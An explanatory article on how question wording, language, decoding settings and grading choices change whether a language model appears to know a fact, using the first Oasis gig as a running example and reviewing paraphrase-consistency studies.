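# How wording, language and decoding settings change what a language model appears to know

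## How a language model is asked for a fact

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Much of that text states facts, and the finished model can reproduce many of them. The parameters contain no list of these facts that a person could read, so anyone who wants to find out whether a model knows something usually has to ask it and judge from the reply. The reply depends on what the model learned in training, but also on the wording and language of the question, the instructions around it, and the way other software turns the model's probabilities into words.

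*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) gave the standard test its name, closed-book question answering. The model receives only the question, without a search engine or document, so a correct answer must come from its parameters or a lucky guess. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every version of a small model called nanochat became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but that improvement reflects reading more than memory. Closed-book tests are still in regular use. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) consists of 2,104 questions that models must answer without tools, all with answers confirmed in Wikipedia.

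### One fact, several questions

On 14 August 1991 the rock band Oasis played their first gig, at the bottom of the bill at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use this fact as an example. For them a fact is a proposition that links two entities, here a band and a club, and many different questions can aim at it:

- "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"
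- A paraphrase: "What well-known group gave its first concert at the Boardwalk?"
- A reversed question: "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?"
- A translation: "Quel groupe célèbre a donné son premier concert au club Boardwalk ?"

A person who knows the fact and reads French can answer all four, but a model may get some right and others wrong. Calderon and colleagues point out that a wrong answer to the Boardwalk question could mean that the fact was never stored in the model's parameters, or that it is stored but this question fails to bring it out. Accuracy on a list of questions cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

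(A point of terminology. Calderon and colleagues label questions by the order in which the source text names the two entities. A text about Oasis names the band first and the club second, so in their terms the question about the club is "direct" and the one about the band, the first in the list above, is "reverse".)

### From the question to a set of probabilities

Before a question reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, describe as the units that a model reads and writes. The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance, and some of the released tokenizers they compare have vocabularies of 200,000. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, and "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all be different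 tokens. Common words tend to be one token and rare ones several. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of the jazz musician Chuck Mangione, whose first name is a single token while his surname splits into "Mang" and "ione".

So two questions that a person would treat as the same reach the model as different sequences. The paraphrase of the Boardwalk question partly overlaps with the original, while the French version shares little with it besides the club's name.

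From the sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the loop that follows: a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the token after that, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$,

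$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

For example, suppose that after the Boardwalk question the model gives the token "The" a probability of 0.45, "Oasis" 0.40 and all other tokens a total of 0.15. "The" could begin the names of many Manchester bands. Suppose that after "The" the model gives "Stone" 0.5, "Smiths" 0.3 and everything else 0.2, and that "Roses" is almost certain to follow "Stone". Then "The Stone Roses" has a probability of about 0.23 (0.45 × 0.5) and "The Smiths" about 0.14 (0.45 × 0.3). "Oasis" is the most probable answer, at 0.40.

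### How the decoder picks an answer

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. With the numbers above, it takes "The", then "Stone", then "Roses" every time. This reply is wrong, even though the right answer was the most likely, because each token is chosen based only on its own probability and not on that of the whole answer. In research on memorised text, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) similarly notes that greedy decoding may not produce the most probable sequence, so it can fail to extract a passage to which the model gives a higher probability.

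The alternative is sampling, in which the decoder draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the product formula to show that this is exactly equivalent to drawing a whole answer from the model's distribution over answers. In the invented example, a sampled reply has a 40% chance of being "Oasis". Most systems also offer a temperature setting, which concentrates the probability on the top choices or spreads it more evenly before the draw.

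The model therefore holds a distribution over answers, and any single reply is either one draw from that distribution or its greedy path. If five points of probability move from "The" to "Oasis", "Oasis" leads by 0.45 to 0.40. Greedy decoding then goes from always wrong to always right, while sampling goes from being right 40% of the time to 45%. A slight change of wording could easily cause a shift of that size, and to an experimenter who looked only at greedy replies, the model would suddenly appear to know the fact.

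With the parameters, prompt, numerical environment and decoding settings all held fixed, greedy decoding returns the same output each time, so *The Token Not Taken* calls it imprecise to say that the model itself is random. The randomness comes from sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that the whole distribution is the meaningful object of study, and that evaluators who insist on one deterministic output often hide what a model can do. The distribution does seem to be the right object of study, but for facts, a single output can also hide a model's errors. In the 0.45 case above, the greedy reply is correct even though most sampled replies are wrong.

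Experimenters cannot always choose the decoding rule. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, warns in its documentation that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. For Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter adds that the request still succeeds but the setting has no effect, so a researcher could request a very low temperature without noticing that nothing had changed. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer, which, as OpenAI explains, the user does not see as part of the answer. The decoder picks each of these tokens as it would any other, and the visible answer depends on all of them.

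### Marking the reply

The model's reply must still be checked against the reference answer. If the reply is "That was Oasis, in Manchester" and the reference answer is "Oasis", an exact string comparison would mark the reply wrong. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, had this problem with a prompt about an instrument John Lennon can play, where "a guitar" and "guitars" should both count as correct. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and then checked whether the reply contained the reference answer. This method accepts both guitar answers, but it would also accept "It wasn't Oasis, it was the Stone Roses" because that reply contains "Oasis".

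Most recent work instead uses an LLM grader, a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then grades the reply. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, helped establish the practice with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Their grader marks each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A reply that contradicts the reference answer in any way is incorrect, even if it is hedged. A reply that neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

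The third mark, for declined questions, matters when comparing models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. (Both models date from 2024.) We can't tell from these figures how many of the declined questions Claude could have answered if it had tried.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves and disagreed with two of the grades, though they say they did not formally study the grader's accuracy. Calderon and colleagues ran one grader on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and another on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. This suggests that the choice of grader model matters little, but it is weaker evidence that the grades are correct, because two models can misread a reply in the same way.

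A grader is also a language model that samples from a distribution, so it can grade the same reply differently each time. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each reply at a very high temperature to find the replies that received inconsistent grades. These included correct answers with extra information attached, soft refusals, and near misses on numbers. In one near miss, the reference answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model answered 180. Because the temperature was far above normal use, the test shows which kinds of reply can be graded inconsistently, but not how often this happens in practice.

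Even graders that apply their rules consistently can disagree, because the rules differ. For example, the reply "Oasis, in 1992" names the right band but gives a year that is off by one. The grader prompt of Calderon and colleagues allows small inaccuracies that do not contradict the question, so the reply counts as correct. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which keeps SimpleQA's three grades, counts a reply as incorrect if it adds a false claim.

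The question may also be at fault. Wei and colleagues required questions with a single indisputable answer, and had writers ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", which could mean either. They still estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is flawed, most often because a question is ambiguous. The Boardwalk question is ambiguous because Sheffield had a Boardwalk too. The Clash, also a famous band, played their first gig there when it was still called the Black Swan, but a model that answered "the Clash" would get no credit.

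### What the experimenter chooses

Testing whether a language model knows a fact involves at least six choices: the wording, the language, the surrounding instructions, the decoding rule, the number of samples and the grading rule. These choices differ across published studies.

| Choice | Calderon and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two phrasings in each direction | About 260 prompts per fact in the full set | One question per fact |
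| Language | English | English | English |
| Instructions | Give only the answer, or think step by step first | Fill the gap with one word, with or without worked examples | In the repeated-question test, a best guess plus a percentage of confidence |
| Decoding | Sampling at temperature 1 | Greedy for accuracy, sampling for confidence | Sampling at temperature 1 in the repeated-question test |
| Samples per question | 8 | 1 greedy reply, plus 100 samples for a subset | 100 in the repeated-question test |
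| Grading | LLM grader with four labels | String matching | LLM grader with three labels |

Oasis played the Boardwalk in August 1991 regardless of the temperature setting or the language of the question, but every row of the table can change whether a model appears to know it. With the first set of invented numbers, eight samples will include "Oasis" at least once about 98% of the time, but "Oasis" will be the majority answer only about 17% of the time. An experimenter who requires one correct reply and one who requires a majority will therefore usually disagree about whether the model knows the fact, even when they look at the same samples. Neither has made a mistake, because they mean different things by "knows", which has several competing formal definitions.

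The disagreement matters because at least three lines of work depend on the verdict about what a model knows. Researchers who try to read knowledge from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between question and answer) want to compare what they find with what the model says, so they need to establish what it can say. Developers who train a model to reply "I don't know" must first sort questions into those it can answer and those it cannot, and sorting them badly teaches the model to refuse what it knows or guess at what it doesn't. Capability evaluators try to establish the most that a model can do, sometimes to decide whether it is safe to release, and a finding that it cannot do something could badly mislead them if it holds for only one wording of the question.

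## Four ways to define knowing a fact

Researchers who test whether a model knows a fact usually pick a definition they can compute from its replies or probabilities. Four definitions are common: one correct answer to one prompt, a majority of correct answers among repeated samples, correct answers across several wordings, and correct answers that score higher than wrong ones. Their results can differ widely. In an invented example, an experimenter asks a model four versions of a question about the first Oasis gig, draws ten samples for each, and grades every reply as correct or incorrect.

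| Version | Question | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At which club did Oasis play their first gig? | 9 | 1 |
| B | Which venue hosted the first Oasis concert? | 6 | 4 |
| C | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | 2 | 8 |
| D | What well-known group gave its first concert at the Boardwalk? | 4 | 6 |

The model gives 21 correct answers out of 40, a mean of 0.525. The four versions follow the design of Calderon and colleagues.

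### One correct answer to one prompt

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the field to a fill-in-the-blank test that Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. Under this definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence is "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __".

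In the invented example, an experimenter who draws a single reply has a 90% chance of concluding that the model knows the fact if the question is version A, and a 20% chance if it is version C. Over thousands of questions these chance effects partly cancel out, so one reply per question may be enough to compare two models' average accuracy, but it is weak evidence about whether a model knows any particular fact.

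A single correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, argue that this rarely happens when a model has to write the answer itself. Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" A model that knew only that the answer is a city would have thousands to choose from.

This seems too optimistic. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) counts capitals as easy to guess, because there are only about 200 of them, and professions too, because a few common ones cover many people. Its experiment uses only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where the range of possible answers is much larger. Lucky guesses are still possible with a large range, because a model doesn't guess evenly across it. A model that had learned only that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester could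 answer version C by naming the most famous Manchester bands, and Oasis would come up fairly often.

Researchers can catch some of these guesses by leaving critical parts out of the input. Fierro and colleagues describe an experiment that did this and discarded any fact the model still got right. For version C, that would mean deleting "at the Boardwalk club". If the model still answers "Oasis", its original answer is poor evidence that it connects the band with the club.

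### More than half of the samples

Drawing several samples makes the verdict depend less on a single draw. Calderon and colleagues give each question $q$ a grade, which is the share of correct replies among those that the grader could mark as correct or incorrect:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Here $c_q$ is the number of correct replies and $i_q$ is the number of incorrect ones. A question passes if $g(q)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.5. In the invented example, versions A and B pass with grades of 0.9 and 0.6, while C and D fail with 0.2 and 0.4. An experimenter who pooled all 40 answers would get 0.525 and conclude that the model knows the fact. If the grader had marked one of the correct replies as wrong, the pooled grade would be exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, and the experimenter would conclude that the model does not know the fact.

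The formula leaves out replies that are partly correct or make no gradable attempt. With three correct replies, one incorrect, two partly correct and two ungradable, the grade is 3/4, although only three of the eight replies were correct. A model that answers correctly once and says "I don't know" seven times gets a perfect grade. Calderon and colleagues omit these replies because any weight they gave them would be subjective. Fewer than 5% of their replies were of this kind, so the choice made little difference to their results, but it could matter a lot for a model that often declines to answer.

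They chose eight samples per question because at that number the share of the roughly 2,000 facts that pass is stable to within about half a percentage point. The result for a single fact is much noisier. A model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time in the long run should pass, but by the binomial formula it has only a 59% chance of getting at least five out of eight right.

More samples would fix this problem by filtering out guesses that vary between samples, but they would not catch a lucky guess that the model makes every time. For example, a model that answers "Oasis" to anything about Manchester clubs will get version C right ten times out of ten.

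### Any wording or every wording

The next definition adds a second layer, because the experimenter now has to combine the verdicts on several questions. Calderon and colleagues do this in two opposite ways. They count a fact $f$ as encoded if at least one question in a set $E_f$ passes, and as known only if every question in another set $Q_f$ passes:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > \tau.$$

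The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one" and $\forall$ means "for every". $Q_f$ contains ordinary questions like versions A to D, while the prompts in $E_f$ give the model as much help as possible without giving the answer. For one fact, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia page on the Scottish band Love and Money, stopping just before it names the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and has to continue the text. In a second version, the same text ends with a direct question about him.

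The reasoning behind the contrast is that one successful reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, while someone who really knows a fact should still recall it when the phrasing or direction changes. The model does not know the Oasis fact, because C and D fail. The 40 answers don't show whether it encodes the fact, because that depends on prompts the invented experimenter never tried.

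Faghih and colleagues apply the same contrast to paraphrases alone, with one greedy reply for each wording. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply to wording $j$ of question $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Over $N$ questions, best-case accuracy and strict accuracy are

$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j r_{ij} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j r_{ij}.$$

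They read the best-case test as an upper bound on what the model could answer and the strict test as a measure of what it answers reliably. If we use a majority of the ten samples in place of the greedy reply, the Oasis fact passes the best-case test because versions A and B pass, but fails the strict test because C and D fail. The result also depends on how many correct samples a version needs to pass. If one out of ten is enough, all four versions pass, and the fact passes the strict test too.

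Best-case accuracy can find facts that an ordinary test would miss, but it is also the measure most easily inflated by lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses "Oasis" one time in ten, independently for each wording. With ten wordings, it will be right at least once 65% of the time. Faghih and colleagues defended this measure by arguing that lucky guesses are rare, which requires the chance of a correct guess to be tiny. If that chance is one in a hundred, ten wordings still produce a false success about 10% of the time. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding is less affected by guessing, because a prompt passes only if more than half of the graded replies are correct.

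Strict accuracy has the opposite weakness, since adding wordings can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A strict score therefore means little without the number of wordings. A model that is right 95% of the time on any one wording, independently of the others, would pass a test with four wordings 81% of the time and one with twenty only 36% of the time. People would probably not do well on such a test either. Many fans who can say where Oasis first played might hesitate if they were given the club and asked for the band.

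Testing more wordings also doesn't separate recall from reasoning. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model could infer the answer to version A without having stored it. Oasis formed in Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a famous club there in the 1990s that put on early gigs by new bands, so the Boardwalk is a likely answer. The researchers run their test for encoding with the model's step-by-step thinking switched off to exclude such inferences. This probably removes most of them, but a model might still combine two facts internally before it writes its first word.

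### Correct answers that score above wrong ones

The definitions so far depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues instead look at how it ranks possible answers, because they want a measure that works equally well on a model's output probabilities and its internal activations.

For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different ways of writing the same answer, and let $W$ be a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ uses the model to give every answer a number. The score for the question is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

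$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all paraphrases of the question. $K^*$ is 1 if $K$ equals 1, which means every pair is in the right order for every paraphrase, and 0 otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per fact in their experiment, because scoring a thousand sampled answers per question already took a lot of compute.

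A real case from their data shows how much depends on $S$. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The list held two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| How the answers are scored | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
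| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct when asked | 5 of 8 |
| A probe on the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

$K^*$ is 1 by the probe, meaning the model knows the fact perfectly, but 0 by the other three scores. The result depends just as much on the list of wrong answers. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have put the correct answer first, and the model would have appeared to know the fact perfectly because the comparison was very easy. Gekhman and colleagues therefore take their wrong answers from the model's own samples, which include plausible ones like "BMW".

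The same dependence appears in the Oasis example. Since $K$ covers paraphrases that share one answer, A and B form one case and C and D another. An answer's score can be the number of times it appears. In A and B the correct answer has a majority, so it outscores every wrong answer and $K$ is 1. Now suppose the eight wrong replies to C are "The Stone Roses" five times and "The Smiths" three times, and the six wrong replies to D are three of each. "Oasis" scores lower than both wrong answers in C and higher than both in D, so $K$ is 0.5 and $K^*$ is 0. If the eight wrong replies to C had instead named eight different bands, "Oasis" would have had the highest score in C with two replies. Both $K$ and $K^*$ would then be 1, which counts as perfect knowledge of the fact even though 14 of the 20 replies are wrong.

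That verdict is defensible, since a model that clearly favours one answer among many scattered alternatives does seem to have learned something. But it is little help to a user, who sees only one reply. The definition can also count a fact as unknown when the model always answers correctly. If the score is the probability of writing the answer, a long phrase such as "the Manchester rock group Oasis" will score very low, and $K^*$ drops to 0 if any wrong answer on the list scores higher. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that one mislabelled answer can flip $K^*$, so their main measure is $K$, which changes less.

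Outsiders often cannot apply the probability-based version of the definition, because most companies do not release the token probabilities of their commercial models. Calderon and colleagues give this as one reason for counting samples instead.

### What philosophers require of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues took five philosophical accounts of knowledge and worked out what each would mean for a language model. On the account they take from Crispin Sartwell, knowledge is just true belief. A lucky guess doesn't count as a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. They therefore require the model to also believe everything that follows logically from the fact and nothing that contradicts it, which is a very demanding condition.

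They tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on the fact that platypuses are mammals. Its answers included that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the test. Many people would fail it too, since many learned at school that mammals don't lay eggs.

The same model does know the fact under some other definitions. One requires a justification as well as a true belief, and Llama supplied one when asked to explain step by step. Another, which Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief lead to correct predictions on relevant matters most of the time, and the rule about eggs is right for nearly all mammals. A fourth, from Linda Zagzebski, requires that the belief come from an honest aim at the truth, but there is no agreed test for that in a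 model. The last treats knowledge as basic rather than as a kind of belief. Its most extreme reading for language models is that a model knows whatever it outputs, which makes the word "know" useless.

In a survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, the account based on an aim at the truth did well with both groups: 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with it. That is awkward, because it is also the hardest to measure. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split 31% to 34%. (The survey dates from 2024, and models have improved enormously since.)

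None of the four operational definitions requires the model to have anything like a justification for its answer. They rely on repetition instead, assuming that an answer is unlikely to be luck if the model gives it across many samples or wordings, or favors it over many rival answers. This assumption is reasonable in practice, but a model can also give an unfounded answer consistently, as the guess about Manchester clubs shows.

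### Partial belief and the need for a threshold

A different tradition in philosophy fits the Oasis results better. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so, to look in the fridge when they want a beer, and to be surprised if there is none. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and a person can have some of them without the others. In cases like gradual learning or forgetfulness, he argues, it can be not quite right to say either that the person believes something or that they don't.

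Some of the tendencies on Schwitzgebel's list are conscious experiences, which a language model may not have. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that dispositionalists disagree over whether to include these, and concludes that AI agents built on language models can have beliefs under almost all the theories it considers. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account and dispute that it handles these in-between cases better than rival theories do.

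If Schwitzgebel is right, "does the model know where Oasis first played?" may be a badly formed question. The model is likely to name the club when given the band, but much less likely to name the band when given the club. Once an experimenter has reported those rates, there may be no further fact about whether the model knows, and the four definitions would then not be competing measurements of one hidden quantity. Schwitzgebel himself thinks flexible talk about belief is more useful than always insisting on a definite answer.

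A graded notion of knowing can still be scientifically useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a single number between 0 and 1 that no one prompt reveals directly. They tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was diagnosing chronic kidney disease, using 16 different prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the number from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out replies correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For weaker models, they were much worse. The cases required judgement under uncertainty rather than recall of facts from training, so the result may not carry over to the Boardwalk example. But it does show that a degree of belief can predict replies that weren't used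 to estimate it.

Despite this objection, somebody usually has to decide whether a model knows a fact. For version C, a developer must choose whether to train the model to reply "Oasis" or "I don't know". Using four categories instead of two only adds more lines to draw. Tests for lying raise the same problem, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore counts a statement as dishonest only if it contradicts a belief that the model expresses consistently across several related questions.

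This reply seems right, but it justifies having a threshold, not any particular one. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that how much of the pattern a person must show before we credit them with a belief depends on the context. An evaluator who worries that a model could reveal something dangerous has reason to use a best-case test, since an attacker may need only one successful wording. A company that wants to rely on a model's answers without checking them should lean towards a strict test.

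Researchers can also report how the verdict changes with the threshold. Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis at several thresholds up to 0.99. The share of facts in each category changed, but their main conclusions held. They also plotted the share of questions that a model would answer correctly at least a given fraction of the time, with fractions ranging from one reply in eight to nearly all replies. In the Oasis example, all four versions pass at a threshold of 20% correct, three at 40%, two at 60%, and only version A at 90%.

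## Rewording the question

In the invented Oasis example, one wording of the question got nine correct replies out of ten and another got six. In real models, ordinary rewordings usually move the average score by only a few points, but they change the answers to many individual questions. Wordings chosen to cause errors lower the score much more.

### Early tests on small models

The fill-in-the-blank test that Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019 measured only accuracy, so it could not show whether an answer depended on the wording. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) points out that the test also covered only about 21,000 entities, all with single-token names. It therefore excluded answers such as "United Kingdom".

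In 2021 Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a test of whether a model fills in a blank the same way when the sentence around it is reworded. According to Faghih and colleagues, it showed that models often answered paraphrased questions inconsistently. ParaRel has an average of 7.3 prompts per fact by Zhao and colleagues' count, but they object that some barely differ, such as "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]". On Zhao and colleagues' more varied set, three versions of Google's BERT gave matching answers to only 15% to 17% of the pairs of prompts about the same fact.

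In all these tests, the experimenters did not know whether the model had learned the fact in the first place. Heinzerling and Inui got around this by teaching the facts themselves. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O", where S is a person and O a place. They added 100,000 statements of the form "S died in O", so that the model could not succeed by linking each person to a single place. It learned 98% of the statements. Then they changed the wording of the birthplace statements:

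| Version | Birthplaces recalled |
|---|---|
| S was born in O | 98% |
| The same, with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| The same, with an exclamation mark | about 90% |
| S, who is from O | 35% |
| A question about where S was born | 32% |
| S is from O | 20% |

"Is from" is not an exact paraphrase of "was born in", since people can be from a town they weren't born in. But the question form asks for the same fact, and the model still failed to recall it for two thirds of the people. The model recalled facts more accurately when its internal representation of the new wording was closer to that of the original (the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.68).

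The failures were also easy to repair. After training on 5 to 50 examples of a similar wording, or up to 500 of a less similar one, the model recalled about 90% of the facts in the new form. The facts were evidently still stored, but the model hadn't connected the two wordings. A copy of the model that had not been trained on ordinary text before learning the statements did far worse, and on the least similar wordings it stayed at 1% to 4% even after 500 examples. If training on a wide range of text is what teaches a model to connect different wordings, current models should do much better than BERT and RoBERTa-base, which were small models of their time.

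### Thirteen models and four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues ran the main recent study of ordinary rewordings. They tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Llama models from Meta, and seven Qwen models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All 13 date from spring 2025 or earlier. The questions came from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (whose questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions), and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500.

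GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase whose word overlap with the original was 80% or more. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the two questions meant the same thing, and a smaller model checked that each implied the other. Five people compared about 1,250 pairs, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

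Every model used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not have changed the answers. A panel of LLMs graded the answers to the factual questions using SimpleQA's three labels.

Suppose a model gets the original Boardwalk question wrong, and then answers five of eight paraphrases correctly, gets two wrong and declines one. Three measures describe what happened:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original label differs from the most common label across the paraphrases. This question counts, because "incorrect" has become "correct".
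- The flip rates cover only changes in correctness. One is the share of originally correct questions that most paraphrases turn into failures, and the other is the share of original failures that most paraphrases turn into correct answers.
- The conflict rate is the share of questions whose paraphrases receive at least two different labels. This question counts here too.

The table gives some of the results, in percent. The changed-correctness column combines the two flip rates, each weighted by the share of questions it applies to.

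| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, paraphrases | Mismatch | Changed correctness | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 21.8 | 1.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 39.2 |
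| Qwen 3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 27.1 |

Across all models and benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points and never by more than 7.3. (Calderon and colleagues found no average effect of phrasing.) But for up to 23% of questions, the label on the original wording differed from the majority label.

The average stays steady because gains and losses cancel. On SimpleQA, after rewording, GPT-4.1 failed 11.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly (4.3% of all questions) and correctly answered 7.2% of those it had first failed (4.4% of all questions). Its majority-vote accuracy rose by just 0.1 points, although almost 9% of the questions switched between right and wrong. A list of the facts GPT-4.1 appears to know would therefore differ noticeably between wordings, even with almost the same score.

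Faghih and colleagues describe the 23% figure as the share of questions whose correctness label changes. That is accurate for MATH-500, where answers are either correct or incorrect. But the factual benchmarks have a third label, "not attempted", so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch. On SimpleQA, for example, Qwen 3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 22% and a conflict rate of 47%, but it answered almost none of the questions correctly under any wording. Nearly all the changes were between guessing and declining to answer. On the two factual benchmarks, the share of questions whose answers changed in correctness was at most about 14% for each of the 13 models.

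In fact, rewording sometimes affected a model's willingness to answer more than its accuracy. GPT-3.5 declined 54% of the original SimpleQA questions and 65% of the paraphrases, while its accuracy fell by only two points. GPT-4o went from 56% to 64%. (In the original SimpleQA test GPT-4o declined just 1% of questions, a difference that probably comes from the instructions around the question.)

Some of the remaining instability may come from faulty paraphrases. If 3% of the SimpleQA paraphrases had changed the meaning, roughly in line with the human check, and each question had eight paraphrases, about 22% of questions would have at least one faulty one. This would have little effect on a majority vote but a large effect on the conflict rate. Faghih and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1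 and halved for GPT-4.1-mini, but hardly changed for weak models. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of the instability in strong models on that benchmark, but very little in weak ones.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Step-by-step reasoning also helped on average across the four benchmarks, but not for recalling obscure facts. With reasoning on, the mismatch rate of Qwen 3 32B fell from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. This may be because reasoning can help a model reject a misconception but can't supply a fact it never learned.

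### Letting the model do the rewording

If a different wording can bring out a fact, a model might answer better by rewording the question first. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA. Their prompt told the model to write several paraphrases, then use them and the original question to give one final answer. They report that performance improved for six of the seven models.

The share of correct answers did rise for those six, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. However, the share of incorrect answers also rose for all six, usually by much more:

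| Model | Correct, before → after | Incorrect, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |

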